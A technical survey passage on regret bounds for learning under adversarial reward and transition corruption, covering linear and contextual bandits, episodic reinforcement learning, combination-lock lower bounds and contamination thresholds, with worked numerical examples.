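With infinitely many actions there may be no smallest gap, because inferior actions can be arbitrarily close to the best one. Zhao and Tan show that a weaker condition gives a bound of nearly the same form. They call a problem sharp if every action's gap is at least a fixed multiple φ of its distance from the best action. On sharp problems, a second algorithm has regret of order log T + √C·log C, with problem-dependent constants that must grow as φ falls. On one curved action set with sharpness about φ, no policy can avoid regret of order min(√T, √(C/φ)), although the cost of information stays bounded.

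If the problem is not sharp, the bound can fail altogether. In one example, there is an action with features (½ + s, s⁴) for every s between −¼ and ¼, and the uncorrupted mean loss is the second feature, s⁴. The best action is s = 0, but nearby actions are almost as good, and s = 0.03 has a mean loss of less than one millionth per round.

The adversary adds a small multiple of the first feature, u·(½ + s), to the mean loss in one environment and subtracts it in the other. This changes no action's mean loss by more than 3u/4. In the first environment the best action moves to s = −(u/4)^(1/3), and in the second to s = +(u/4)^(1/3). In both it beats s = 0 by

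3·(u/4)^(4/3).

With u = 1/(8√T), the learner cannot reliably detect the direction of the shift in T rounds. Any action with s ≥ 0 loses at least 3·(u/4)^(4/3) in the first environment, and any action with s ≤ 0 loses at least that much in the second. Zhao and Tan prove that the regret in one of the environments is at least T/4 times this amount, which is of order T^(1/3). The total corruption is at most 3√T/32, so the regret is at least of order C^(2/3). Therefore no policy, even one that knows the honest losses, can guarantee O(log T + √C) on this action set for all T and C.

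Replacing the fourth power in the second feature with a higher even power p gives regret of order C^((p−2)/(p−1)). This exponent approaches 1 as p grows, so no bound with a fixed power of C below 1 can hold on all these action sets, even with extra logarithmic factors.

The constants are small, as in the quiet-interval theorem. For a million rounds and the fourth power, the budget C is about 94 and the proven regret is 0.74, while √C is about 9.7. The proven regret exceeds √C only after more than 10^19 rounds.

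The result also holds only if regret is measured on the corrupted rewards. The clean losses are the same in both environments, so a learner who always plays s = 0 has no clean-reward regret in either, whatever the adversary does.

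## How dimension multiplies the cost in linear and contextual bandits

With K = 1,000,000 advertisements, an added regret of KC from corruption is more than a platform could lose. Platforms therefore describe advertisements by features such as topic, format and price, and learn how much each feature matters. The added regret then depends on the number of features d instead of the number of advertisements. Up to logarithmic factors, it is of order d·C against a strong adversary and √d·C against a weak one, even if the learner knows C.

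In a linear bandit, each action is a known vector a of d numbers. Its mean reward is the inner product

⟨a, θ⟩ = a₁θ₁ + … + a_dθ_d

with a parameter vector θ that the learner does not know. Both vectors have length at most 1 here, so mean rewards lie between −1 and 1. K separate arms are the special case d = K, in which action i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. In general the actions share features, and one reward carries information about many of them.

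In a linear contextual bandit, the set of available actions changes from round to round, for example because the features describe both the advertisement and the current visitor. Regret then compares the learner's action in each round with the best one available in that round.

Without corruption, the best possible regret for large action sets is of order d√T, up to logarithms. With d = 100 features and T = 1,000,000 rounds, this is 100,000. A corruption budget of C = 1,000 adds about dC = 100,000 to the regret if the adversary is strong and √d·C = 10,000 if it is weak, ignoring constants.

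### Orthogonal actions need separate evidence

Bogunovic and colleagues prove the Ω(dC) bound by adapting the earlier K-arm argument to a linear bandit. The actions are the d coordinate vectors, and in environment i the parameter θ is the i-th coordinate vector, so action i has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. As before, the adversary reports a reward of 0 whenever the learner takes action i.

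Suppose d = 100 and C = 1,000. After 50,000 rounds, the learner has played at least 50 actions fewer than 1,000 times each. If the good action is one of them, the learner has lost at least 49,000 in reward. For every learner, there is an environment in which this happens with probability at least one half.

Knowing C does not help, because the 1,001 plays that settle the matter for one action carry no information about the other 99.

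The bound holds for this action set, but with some richer sets the adversary needs more corruption to hide the environment. Suppose the learner could also play vectors whose entries are all +0.1 or −0.1. In environment i, such an action gives a reward of +0.1 or −0.1, depending on the sign of its i-th entry. Each play tests all 100 directions at once, so the adversary must use 0.1 units of its budget every time to report zero instead. A budget of 1,000 then lasts 10,000 plays, and the learner loses about 10,000 instead of 49,000.

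### Small errors that add up across features

When the actions are the coordinate vectors, a weak adversary gains nothing from a large d. As the section on multi-armed bandits showed, it has to corrupt the good action in every round, and the learner loses about C. The adversary does better when actions combine many features. Suppose d = 100 and the adversary makes each coordinate action look better by 0.01. A learner who estimates θ from these actions alone overestimates every entry by 0.01. For an action with 0.1 in every position, the predicted reward is then wrong by 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, ten times the error on any single coordinate action. In general, the error grows by a factor of √d.

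This example defeats one method of estimation. For a bound on all learners, Liu and colleagues rely on work by Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2020) on misspecified linear models, in which mean rewards are only approximately linear. Their idea is to use far more actions than dimensions. In d dimensions at most d nonzero vectors can be exactly orthogonal, but exponentially many can be nearly so. A version of the argument runs as follows:

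1. Fill k vectors with random signs and divide every entry by √d, so that each vector has length 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, two of them have an inner product above γ in size with probability at most 2·exp(−dγ²/2). With γ = 2√(log k/d), some choice of signs keeps all pairs below γ.
2. In environment i, let θ be the i-th vector. Action i pays 1, and every other action pays between −γ and γ.
3. The adversary reports 0 for all actions except i. This changes no reward by more than γ, so by the weak count the budget lasts for at least n = C/γ rounds.
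4. Until it tries action i, the learner sees only zeros. With k = 2n actions, it fails to find i within n rounds with probability at least one half, averaged over i.
5. Each of those rounds loses at least 1 − γ.

The average regret is therefore at least

½·(1 − γ)·C/γ = ¼·(1 − γ)·C·√(d/log k).

The adversary in this proof makes the same changes in every round, regardless of what the learner does. Randomising does not help the learner, because the average over i applies to any sequence of coin tosses. The proof requires T ≥ n and d > 4·log k, where log k is of order log(dC).

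The logarithm and the constant matter at moderate sizes. For d = 100 and C = 1,000, γ is about 0.57 and the √d construction proves regret of only about 375, while the simple argument for separate arms gives nearly 1,000. With this budget, the √d construction is stronger only above about 300 dimensions, and at d = 10,000 it gives about 7,300. The figure of 10,000 for 100 features describes how regret scales, not the regret that the theorem guarantees.

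### Misspecification as corruption in every round

The same construction works without an adversary. Suppose the true mean reward f(a) of each action is within ε of ⟨a, θ⟩. To the learner, this looks like a linear bandit in which an adversary shifts each reward by up to ε every round, so C = εT. The construction is the case where f = 1 for one action and f = 0 for the rest, with ε = γ.

A learner whose model is wrong by at most 1% on every action can therefore lose about 10% of the reward in every round when d = 100, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Misspecification results are stated for regret on the true rewards f, which correspond here to the corrupted rewards. Measuring regret on the uncorrupted rewards instead changes it by at most 2εT, which is small compared with √d·εT when d is large.

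Errors that shrink as actions get better do much less harm. Liu and colleagues study models whose error on each action is at most ρ times that action's gap. For ρ up to order 1/√d, they achieve regret Õ(d√T), the same rate as with an exact model. A learner that eliminates actions in phases illustrates why. If all remaining gaps are below g, the errors are below ρg and the estimates are wrong by about √d·ρg. When √d·ρ is a small constant, the learner can drop every action with a gap above g/2 and repeat the step.

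This limit on ρ is nearly the best possible. In the construction above, every inferior action has gap 1 and error at most γ, so ρ = 2√(log k/d), and finding the good action still takes about k rounds. Liu and colleagues use this construction to refute an earlier conjecture that a constant ρ would be harmless. They also show that treating the errors as strong corruption gives a weaker guarantee here, since the dC bound covers only ρ up to order 1/d.

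### How much one observation can weigh

The upper bounds for a fixed action set come from an optimal design, a probability distribution p over the actions that keeps every action's reward reasonably easy to estimate. Let G be the average of the matrix a·aᵀ when a comes from p. An optimal design guarantees bᵀG⁻¹b ≤ d for every action b. After m draws from p, the learner estimates the reward of b as

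(1/m) · Σ_t (bᵀG⁻¹a_t) · r_t,

so the reward r_t enters with weight bᵀG⁻¹a_t. No weight exceeds d in size. The average squared weight is bᵀG⁻¹b, which is also at most d, so the average size of a weight is at most √d.

A strong adversary can wait for the observations with the largest weights and shift the estimate by dC/m. A weak adversary must commit to its corruption before the draw, so each unit of its budget is multiplied by an average weight of at most √d, and the shift is about √d·C/m. For the 100 coordinate vectors, the uniform distribution is an optimal design. An observation of one of these vectors has weight 100 in the estimate for that action and 0 in the estimates for the other 99. For the action with 0.1 in every position, every observation has weight 10, which is the factor of ten in the earlier example.

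Liu and colleagues use this calculation in an algorithm for known budgets. It works in phases that double in length, draws each action afresh from an optimal design for the surviving actions, and drops actions that look worse than the best by more than a threshold. The threshold allows for noise and a corruption error of Z/m, where m is the number of rounds in the phase and Z is √d·C for a weak adversary and dC for a strong one. In the next phase, which has 2m rounds, corruption therefore adds at most order Z/m to the regret per round. This adds up to order Z per phase and Z·log T over the game, so the total regret is Õ(d√T + √d·C) for a weak adversary and Õ(d√T + dC) for a strong one. An earlier elimination algorithm by Bogunovic and colleagues had a corruption term of d^(3/2)·C, which is a million in the running example.

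The fresh draw in every round is essential. Liu and colleagues prove that every deterministic algorithm has regret Ω(d√T + dC), even when C is the weak measure. A weak adversary can predict such an algorithm's choices, so the weak and strong counts are equal and the orthogonal construction applies. In the running example, predictable choices raise the corruption term from 10,000 to 100,000. An algorithm that fixes how often to play each action in a phase and then plays the actions in a set order has the same weakness.

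Deterministic algorithms can still perform well when there are small errors in every round. Liu and colleagues tighten the analysis of one such algorithm, published in 2021, and show that its corruption term is √d times the measure √(T·Σ_t ε_t(a_t)²). With d = 100, if the adversary spreads 1,000 units of corruption evenly over a million rounds, the measure is 1,000 and the term is 10,000. If it concentrates them in 1,000 of those rounds, the measure is about 31,600 and the term is about 316,000, which is worse than dC = 100,000. The orthogonal construction concentrates the corruption because the adversary acts only when the learner takes the good action.

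### When the available actions change

Elimination requires playing the same actions repeatedly, which may not be possible in a contextual bandit. The usual method is regression with a bonus for uncertainty. The learner computes an estimate θ̂ of θ by least squares on all past rewards. In each round it takes the action x that maximizes ⟨θ̂, x⟩ + β·u(x), where u(x) measures how uncertain the reward of x remains given the past data. If β is large enough to cover the error in θ̂, the learner's regret in that round is at most 2β·u(x).

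Without corruption, β is of order √d and the uncertainties add up to order √(dT), which gives a regret bound of order d√T. But one unit of corruption can shift θ̂ by a constant amount if it alters a reward from a poorly explored direction. The standard analysis therefore adds C to β, which adds C·√(dT) to the regret bound. In the running example, this added term is ten million, more than the learner could lose in a million rounds.

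He and colleagues solve this problem by giving uncertain observations less weight in the regression. An observation of x gets weight

w = min(1, α/u(x)),

so that one unit of corruption moves the estimate by at most α. They choose α of order √d/C, and the whole budget then moves the estimate by no more than order √d, about as much as the noise does. With d = 100 and C = 1,000, α is 0.01, and an observation with uncertainty 0.5 gets weight 0.02.

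Lower weights slow down learning, but the delay is affordable. The rounds with full weight still contribute at most order √(dT) to the sum of uncertainties. In every other round w = α/u, so u = w·u²/α. The sum of w·u² over all rounds is at most of order d, up to logarithms, because each observation reduces the remaining uncertainty in the d directions. The rounds with reduced weight therefore contribute about d/α = √d·C. Multiplying both parts by β, which is of order √d, gives

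Õ(d√T + dC).

The Ω(dC) lower bound for a fixed action set also applies when the action set changes, because a fixed set is a special case of a changing one. This rate is therefore optimal against strong adversaries for a learner who knows C. Later work extended the weighting to comparisons between pairs of actions.

Against weak adversaries, the lower bound for the contextual problem is still √d·C, but the best upper bound in Liu and colleagues' 2024 survey of results is dC, from weighted regression. They list closing this gap as an open problem. Weighted regression with a fixed tie-breaking rule cannot close it, because it is deterministic. Other contextual algorithms reach a factor of √d when the corruption is spread evenly over the rounds, so the difficulty is with concentrated attacks. He and colleagues also leave open whether their algorithm can match the √d·εT rate for misspecified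 models.

The corruption term for the greedy algorithm with randomly perturbed features, described in the section on unknown budgets, also grows at least linearly with d. The term is C·log T/λ, where λ is a lower bound on the average squared component of the features in every direction. The squared components in d perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so λ is at most 1/d and the term is at least dC·log T. Bogunovic and colleagues describe the bound as essentially optimal when λ is constant, which is possible only if the dimension is fixed.

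Bogunovic and colleagues also tested unprotected algorithms on film ratings with 15 features. In each of 20,000 rounds, the learner chose among 30 films drawn at random from 1,682, and the adversary had a budget of 150. The greedy algorithm, LinUCB and Thompson sampling all recovered from the attacks without deliberate perturbation of the features. They suggest that the films were varied enough to have the same effect as perturbation, and they caution that stronger attacks might still cause linear regret.

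### When the clean rewards change too

So far θ has been fixed. In an adversarial linear bandit, the clean rewards have a parameter θ_t that may change arbitrarily from round to round, and the learner competes with the best fixed action over the whole game. This model does not cover corruption, because a falsified reward need not be linear in the features, may depend on the action the learner has drawn, and does not count towards the clean-reward regret.

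Against a weak adversary, Liu and colleagues obtain Õ(d√T + √d·C), the same rate as for a fixed θ. Against a strong adversary, they obtain √(d³T) + dC, which has the right corruption term but a larger term for the uncorrupted case. With 100 features and a million rounds, √(d³T) equals the number of rounds.

Di and Gu removed the extra factor of √d in October 2026. Their regret is Õ(√(dT·log K) + dC) for K actions and a known budget, and Õ(d√T + dC) for general bounded action sets. Both bounds hold with high probability against an adversary who sees the drawn action and its clean reward. For fixed action sets, letting the clean rewards change arbitrarily therefore no longer increases the regret rate under either kind of corruption. Two language models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, proposed the core of the algorithm and the main proof strategy, and Di and Gu checked the proofs.

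Di and Gu give each action a radius that never shrinks, to limit the weights that a strong adversary could exploit. They build the reward estimates so that a falsification of size c shifts an action's estimate by at most 3c times that action's radius, whichever action the learner has drawn. Over the game, corruption can lower an action's estimated total by at most 3C times its final radius.

The algorithm adds a bonus slightly larger than this to each action's total, so the best action doesn't look worse than it is. The bonuses also make the learner more likely to choose inferior actions with large radii. Since the radii are all lengths measured with a single d-dimensional matrix that grows slowly, this adds regret of only order d·log(dT) for each unit of C.

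These rates do not yet come with practical algorithms. For a finite action set, each round requires solving a max–min problem whose inner part is not convex in the ordinary sense, and Di and Gu leave open how to design an efficient solver with guarantees. For a general action set, they run the algorithm on a grid of up to (1 + 2T)^d points, which is about 10^630 for 100 features and a million rounds.

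Liu and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for strong adversaries, but its regret is Õ(d³√T + d^(5/2)·C), and in the running example the corruption term alone is 100 million. Their simpler algorithm for weak adversaries has a corruption term of order d·√(log T)·C. Avoiding the harder computation therefore increases the corruption term by a factor of about √d, the same factor that separates the weak and strong adversaries.

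## Corrupted transitions in episodic reinforcement learning

In every problem so far, a false reward misled the learner about its choice in a single round. In episodic reinforcement learning, the adversary can also corrupt the transition that follows an action, which affects the rest of the episode.

Suppose a visit to the advertising platform lasts H = 20 page views, and visitors click on a tenth of the advertisements they see. The platform has to learn which advertisement to show first, because some drive visitors away. If a bot leaves right after the first advertisement, the platform records no clicks for the other 19 views, where an honest visitor would have clicked 1.9 times on average. If the bot had corrupted the reward for one view instead, by suppressing a click, it could have hidden only that click. When the reward at every step is between 0 and 1 and the adversary shifts the next-state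 distribution at step h by a total variation distance of δ, the value of a policy can change by up to δ(H − h). Many papers scale the rewards so that the total for an episode is at most 1. Converting their regret to rewards of up to 1 per step requires multiplying it by H.

False transitions also make the choice of benchmark more important. One can compare the learner with the best policy for the clean environment or with the best policy for the altered environments. If C limits the total change in the value of every policy, the two kinds of regret differ by at most 2C, for the same reason as in bandits. When the adversary alters every episode, C is of order T, where T is the number of episodes. No learner can then guarantee sublinear regret against the clean environment, though low regret against the altered environments may still be possible.

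### State–action pairs as arms

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP*, study the clean benchmark with finitely many states. Their C is the number of episodes that the adversary corrupts, and the total reward in an episode is at most 1. After each action, the adversary may report a false reward and a false next state without changing the true state, so a deceived learner chooses its next actions for a state it is not in. Wu and colleagues prove that every learner, even one that knows C, has regret Ω(SAC) in some environment once T is at least 2SAC.

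The K-arm argument from the section on multi-armed bandits explains the factor SA. Suppose the first four steps form a binary tree of choices that lets the learner reach any of 16 end states, where it takes one of ten actions. Only one of the 160 combinations of end state and action gives a reward of 1, and the rest give 0. With C = 1,000, a strong adversary can hide the good combination the first 1,000 times the learner tries it. Averaged over the possible positions of the good combination, the learner loses about 80,000. The tree has 31 states, so this is about a quarter of SAC, which is 310,000. The factor S appears because the learner can choose its end state. If chance picked the end state, a wrong action would lose reward only in the one state that has a good action, and the loss would be of order AC.

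The adversary in this construction falsifies only rewards. Yet Wu and colleagues also give an algorithm for known C whose regret, with false states allowed, is

Õ(√(SAT) + S²A + SAC),

where H appears only in logarithms. When C counts corrupted episodes, false transitions therefore add no more to the worst-case regret than false rewards do, up to logarithmic factors.

### A separate budget for every step

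The horizon reappears when the budget applies to each step separately. Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, assume that the learner knows the rewards, which add up to at most 1 per episode, and that the adversary corrupts only transitions. It sees the state and action at step h of episode t and replaces the true next-state distribution P with P_t. The size of this change is the largest relative change in the probability of any next state x′:

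c = max over x′ of |P_t(x′)/P(x′) − 1|.

For each of the H steps, these amounts sum to at most C over all episodes, so the total over all steps is at most HC. The adversary cannot send the learner to a state that is impossible under P.

Under this measure, the same change in probability counts for much more when the outcome was originally rare. The adversary can reduce a next state's probability from 50% to 1% with 0.98 units. Raising a probability from 1% to 50% takes 49 units, although the total variation distance is the same.

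The lower bound uses an environment with four states, d actions and a different good action at each step:

1. The learner starts in a waiting state. At each step it stays there with probability 1 − 1/H and moves to a decision state with probability 1/H, whatever it does.
2. In the decision state, the good action for that step leads to a goal state with probability 3/4. Every other action leads there with probability 1/4. Otherwise the learner ends up in a failure state.
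3. The learner stays in the goal or failure state until the end of the episode. The goal state then pays 1.

A wrong action in the decision state thus loses 1/2. The learner reaches that state at most once per episode, and the good action at one step gives no information about the good action at another, so the learner faces a separate bandit problem with d arms at each step.

The adversary makes the good action look like the others by lowering its success probability from 3/4 to 1/4. This triples the probability of failure, so each change uses 2 units of the corruption budget C. With C = 1,000, the adversary can hide each step's good action for 500 tries.

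Take d = 10 actions and H = 20 steps. Averaged over the ten possible good actions, the learner makes at least 500 × 9/2 = 2,250 wrong choices at each step before it can identify the good one, and loses at least 1,125. The construction works for H − 2 = 18 of the steps, which gives a total loss of about 20,000. Ye and colleagues prove a smaller bound,

(H − 2)(d − 1)C/64,

or about 2,530 here. It holds even for a learner that knows C.

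Their proof assumes that in dC/2 visits to the decision state, at least half the actions get fewer than C/2 tries on average, which is false for a learner that tries them all equally often. Averaging over the position of the good action avoids this problem, and the theorem's constant then holds for every C of at least 2.

The theorem also requires enough episodes for the learner to meet each of these bandit problems often. The learner reaches the decision state at a given step with probability at least 1/(eH), where e ≈ 2.718, and the proof needs dC/2 visits. This leads to the condition

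T > e·dCH + 2e²H²·log 32,

about 564,000 episodes in the example. A requirement of order dCH is unavoidable, because a learner can lose at most 1 per episode.

The factor H in the bound comes from giving the adversary a separate budget C at each step. If C limited the total corruption over all steps, the adversary would have only C/H per step, and the same construction would give a loss of order dC for any horizon.

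Ye and colleagues match the bound with an algorithm that keeps every model of the transitions whose likelihood, given the data, is close to the highest. It then follows the best policy for the most optimistic of these models. Like the weighted regression of He and colleagues, it gives less weight to observations from poorly explored states and actions. Because a single observation can rule out a model that assigns it a probability near zero, using likelihoods requires the extra assumption that probabilities under any candidate model and under the true one differ by at most a factor of B.

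In a linear Markov decision process, where transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action, the regret is

Õ(H·log B·√(dT·log M) + dHC)

for M candidate models. The four-state environment is of this kind, with d + 3 features, so the corruption term dHC is optimal up to constants and logarithms. The constants matter, however. In the example dHC is 200,000, about 80 times the proven lower bound. The algorithm also has to search through all M models in every episode.

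### When the learner does not know the budget

The first regret bound for corrupted transitions appeared in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019). It does not require the learner to know C, but its worst-case regret is of order C√T + C², where C counts corrupted episodes and factors of S, A and H are left out. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, removed the product with √T. They measure false rewards by a total C_r and false transitions by a total C_p, and their bound against weak adversaries is

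√T + (1 + C_p)(C_p + C_r).

If the adversary falsifies only rewards, the corruption term is just C_r. The square appears only when transitions are falsified, which suggests that with false transitions, not knowing the corruption budget might increase regret even against a weak adversary.

Wei and colleagues showed that they do not. For finitely many states, their method from the section on unknown budgets starts from an algorithm that assumes a corruption level θ and has regret √(SAT) + S²A + SAθ, up to logarithms and powers of H. The method keeps the order √T + C when C is unknown. With a million episodes and C = 500, and ignoring factors of S, A and H, the 2019 bound is of order 750,000, the bound of Chen and colleagues is of order 251,000, and the bound of Wei and colleagues is of order 1,500.

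The linear dependence on C is optimal, since even a weak adversary can force a regret of C/2 in a bandit. It is less clear whether the factor SA is necessary. The Ω(SAC) bound requires an adversary that sees the action, and in bandits a weak adversary adds only order C to the regret, regardless of the number of arms.

Comparing these results also depends on how each defines C. Wei and colleagues define the corruption in an episode as H times the largest change in the expected reward plus the expected value of the next state, over all states, actions and assignments of next-state values between 0 and 1. They include the factor H because changes at the H steps can add up, so the total corruption bounds the change in the value of every policy. The table compares the measures when an adversary lowers a success probability from 3/4 to 1/4 at one step of a 20-step episode.

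| Paper | What C adds up | Size of this change | Adversary | Budget known? | Corruption term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | corrupted episodes | 1 | strong | yes | SAC |
| Ye and colleagues | relative changes in probability, separately for each step | 2 | strong | yes | dHC |
| Chen and colleagues | absolute changes in probability | 1 | weak | no | C², without S, A and H |
| Wei and colleagues | H times the largest change in expected value | 10 | weak | no | C, without S, A and H |

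Not knowing C still increases regret against a strong adversary, because the replay argument applies to bandits, which are a special case with one state and one step. Chen and colleagues give a second algorithm for this case, with regret of order √T + (C_p + C_r)². Ye and colleagues instead have the learner guess the budget, as He and colleagues do for linear contextual bandits.

### Competing with the best policy for the altered environments

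Under the second benchmark, false rewards alone do little harm. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) lets an adversary choose the rewards freely in every episode while the unknown transitions stay fixed. The regret is of order HS√(AT), up to logarithms and a term that hardly grows with T. The bound does not depend on the amount of corruption, as with Exp3 in bandits.

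Changing transitions are much harder to handle. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) credits Jin and colleagues (2023) with a regret bound of order √T + C_p against this benchmark. The bound does not depend on the corruption of the losses, but it is uninformative if the transitions change substantially in every episode.

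Such changes can occur without data tampering. In a game, the opponent's moves help determine the next state, so an opponent who changes strategy between episodes changes the learner's transitions. Tian and colleagues (2021) and Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) proved that regret in such games can grow exponentially with H. Schlisselberg and colleagues extended the bound to any number of states and actions, using a construction that resembles a combination lock.

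The lock has a good state and a bad state, and its combination is a secret sequence of H actions. At each step, the correct action keeps the learner in the good state, while a wrong one moves it to the bad state for the rest of the episode. The good state has a slightly lower average loss at the end. If the same state were good in every episode, the learner could see when it had made a mistake and find the combination one step at a time. With two actions, a mistake at a step reveals the correct action there, so for H = 20 the learner would need at most about 20 failed tries.

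But the adversary decides afresh, at random, which state is good at each step of each episode. The learner sees where it is but not whether that state is good, so only the final loss carries any information, and it depends only on whether the whole sequence was right. The learner therefore faces a bandit with A^H arms, and its regret is of order

√(A^H·T).

With two actions and a million episodes, the bound is about 32,000 for H = 10 and 181,000 for H = 15. For H = 20 there are more action sequences than episodes, so the learner cannot try them all. Using separate locks for different pairs of states raises the bound to √(A^H·S·T).

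The difficulty comes from not seeing what other actions would have done. Schlisselberg and colleagues work out the regret for four kinds of feedback, for policies that depend only on the current state and step:

| What the learner sees after an episode | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| all losses and all transition probabilities | √(H³·S·T·log A) | √(H³·S·T·log A) |
| losses on its own path, all transition probabilities | √(H³·S·A·T) | √(H³·S²·A·T·log A) |
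| all losses, only its own path | √(A^(H−1)·S·T) | √(A^H·S·T) |
| only its own path and the losses on it | √(A^H·S·T) | √(A^H·S·T) |

The last two rows leave out logarithmic factors and powers of H. In the lock, a learner that saw the transition probabilities would know the combination after one episode.

The polynomial bounds in the first two rows don't apply to computing time. The algorithms behind them keep a weight for each of the A^(HS) deterministic policies, which is about a trillion weights for two states, two actions and 20 steps. A faster algorithm with similar guarantees is unlikely to exist. Schlisselberg and colleagues cite a result by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2013) that achieving sublinear regret in this problem is computationally hard, even when the learner sees all losses and transitions after every episode.

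### Policies that remember the episode

In a fixed environment, a policy gains nothing by depending on how it reached the current state, but it can gain from this when the transitions vary between episodes. Suppose an environment has two versions, and the adversary picks one at random for each episode, with equal probability. The first step leads to state X in the first version and to state Y in the second. Both states then lead to state Z, where action 1 is rewarded in the first version and action 2 in the second. A policy that depends only on the current state chooses the rewarded action half the time, while one that also uses the previous state can always choose it.

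In *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) compare the learner with the best policy that may use the whole history of the episode. They show that regret can grow more slowly than T even when the adversary picks new transitions in every episode, and they prove a matching lower bound. Schlisselberg and colleagues give the rate as √((SA)^H·T), up to logarithmic factors. With two states, two actions and H = 20, (SA)^H is about a trillion, compared with about a million for A^H, so the guarantee becomes informative only after roughly a trillion episodes.

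### An adversary confined to a few steps

Often only a few parts of a system are open to attack, such as one vulnerable router in a network. Schlisselberg and colleagues study an adversary that may choose the losses at every step but the transitions at only Λ fixed steps of each episode. The transitions at all other steps stay the same. Even with Λ = 1, the corruption C can be of order T, so a bound of the form √T + C would be useless. Even so, the learner's regret is exponential only in Λ.

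Algorithms for fixed transitions usually choose a policy through the probabilities with which it reaches each state and takes each action. These probabilities now vary between episodes even for a fixed policy. Schlisselberg and colleagues split them into two factors. For each possible record c of what happened at the earlier adversarial steps (the state, the action and the next state), they write

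q(s, a) = Σ_c μ(s, a, c)·ρ(c).

Here q(s, a) is the probability of reaching state s and taking action a at a given step. The factor ρ(c) is the probability that the adversary's transitions lead to the next states in c, given the states and actions in c. The other factor, μ, depends only on the policy and the fixed transitions. The learner can therefore optimise μ as if the transitions were never corrupted and treat ρ(c) as part of the loss. Each adversarial step multiplies the number of records by S²A, which makes the bound exponential in Λ.

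If the learner knows which steps are adversarial, its regret against history-dependent policies is of order

H·S^Λ·√(S·A^(Λ+1)·T),

plus terms that do not depend on Λ. If the adversarial steps are consecutive and the comparison is with policies that see only the current state and step, the leading term falls to H·√(S³·A^(Λ+1)·T), because the learner can treat its plan for the whole block as a single choice. This algorithm is not computationally efficient.

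With two states, two actions, 20 steps and a million episodes, this leading term is 160,000 if two consecutive steps are adversarial. One of the remaining terms, H²S√(AT), is about 1.1 million, so the adversarial steps contribute only a small part of the bound. The possible loss is 20 million. With ten adversarial steps, the leading term rises to about 2.6 million. Some exponential growth in the number of adversarial steps is unavoidable, because the adversary can build a combination lock from the steps it controls.

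A learner that does not know which steps are adversarial can keep a copy of the algorithm for every possible set of Λ steps and use Exp3 to choose which one to run in each episode. With two adversarial steps out of 20, this takes 190 copies. Each copy learns only from the episodes in which it runs, so the learner must sometimes pick a copy at random, which adds regret of order T^(2/3). Schlisselberg and colleagues believe that a method designed to detect the adversarial steps could do better.

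## Contamination fractions at which the best arm cannot be found

An adversary that can alter a fixed fraction ε of the samples can alter more of them as the data grows. If ε is large enough relative to the gap between the arms' mean rewards, the learner cannot find the best arm however many samples it takes, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T.

The threshold depends on whether chance or the adversary picks the samples to alter. Under blind replacement, each sample is open to replacement with probability ε, and the adversary decides only what to put in its place. The statistician Peter Huber introduced this contamination model in 1964. An inspecting adversary sees the uncorrupted reward before deciding whether to replace it, and can replace at most a share ε of the samples. For now, ε is a share of each arm's samples.

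### Two arms that pay 0.6 and 0.5

Let arm A pay 1 with probability 0.6 and arm B pay 1 with probability 0.5, and otherwise 0, so that Δ = 0.1. Under blind replacement, the adversary does the most damage by putting a 0 in place of A's samples and a 1 in place of B's. The observed means are then 0.6(1 − ε) for A and 0.5(1 − ε) + ε for B. They are equal when Δ(1 − ε) = ε, which gives

ε = Δ/(1 + Δ) = 1/11 ≈ 9.1%.

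Both arms then show a mean of 6/11, or about 0.545.

The proof also needs the mirror-image environment, where A's mean reward is 0.5 and B's is 0.6, because equal observed means alone do not prove that the learner cannot identify the better arm. In this environment, the adversary puts 1s in A's samples and 0s in B's. Each arm's observed reward is again 1 with probability 6/11, independently in every round, so the observations have exactly the same distribution as before. The learner's error probabilities in the two environments therefore add up to 1 after any number of samples. Over a million rounds, its expected regret is at least 50,000 in at least one of the environments. An adversary with a larger ε can do the same by leaving some of the samples it controls unaltered.

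An inspecting adversary needs to corrupt only 5% of each arm's samples. It changes 1s to 0s in A's samples and 0s to 1s in B's, so that both arms have an observed mean of 0.55. In general, its threshold is Δ/2, half the gap between the arms' true means. The blind adversary needs a larger fraction because many of its replacements change nothing. Of the samples it replaces, 40% of those from A were already 0 and half of those from B were already 1.

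Below the threshold, the better arm has the higher observed mean in the long run, but the learner may need many more samples to identify it. The number of samples needed grows as one over the square of the gap between the observed means. With blind replacement at 5%, the observed means can be as close as 0.57 and 0.525, which requires about five times as many samples as clean data. At 9%, the gap can shrink to 0.001, which requires about 10,000 times as many.

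A learner can also find the better arm at contamination fractions too high for it to confirm the choice. Suppose the learner knows that ε is 5% and observes means of 0.57 for A and 0.525 for B. The honest means could be 0.547 for A and 0.553 for B, which would make B better. To rule out that B is better, the learner needs an observed gap above ε, and the adversary can prevent such a gap once ε reaches Δ/(2 + Δ), or about 4.8% when Δ = 0.1. Against an inspecting adversary, the observed gap must exceed 2ε, and the limit falls to Δ/4, or 2.5%. Under blind replacement with ε between 4.8% and 9.1%, a learner that picks the arm with the higher observed mean is right but may be unable to prove it, unless it knows in advance that the honest gap is at least 0.1.

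### The condition for other reward distributions

Let P and Q be the honest reward distributions of two arms. A blind adversary can make the arms look identical exactly when

TV(P, Q) ≤ ε/(1 − ε),

where TV is the total variation distance. It needs distributions G and G′ of false rewards with (1 − ε)P + εG = (1 − ε)Q + εG′, which means that G′ − G = (P − Q)(1 − ε)/ε. The positive part of P − Q has a total mass of TV(P, Q). After scaling by (1 − ε)/ε, it has to fit into G′, whose total mass is 1. An inspecting adversary can move each distribution by ε in total variation, so its condition is TV(P, Q) ≤ 2ε. For rewards of 0 or 1, the distance is simply Δ. Similar calculations give the floors for policies and the thresholds for pairwise labels in the next two sections.

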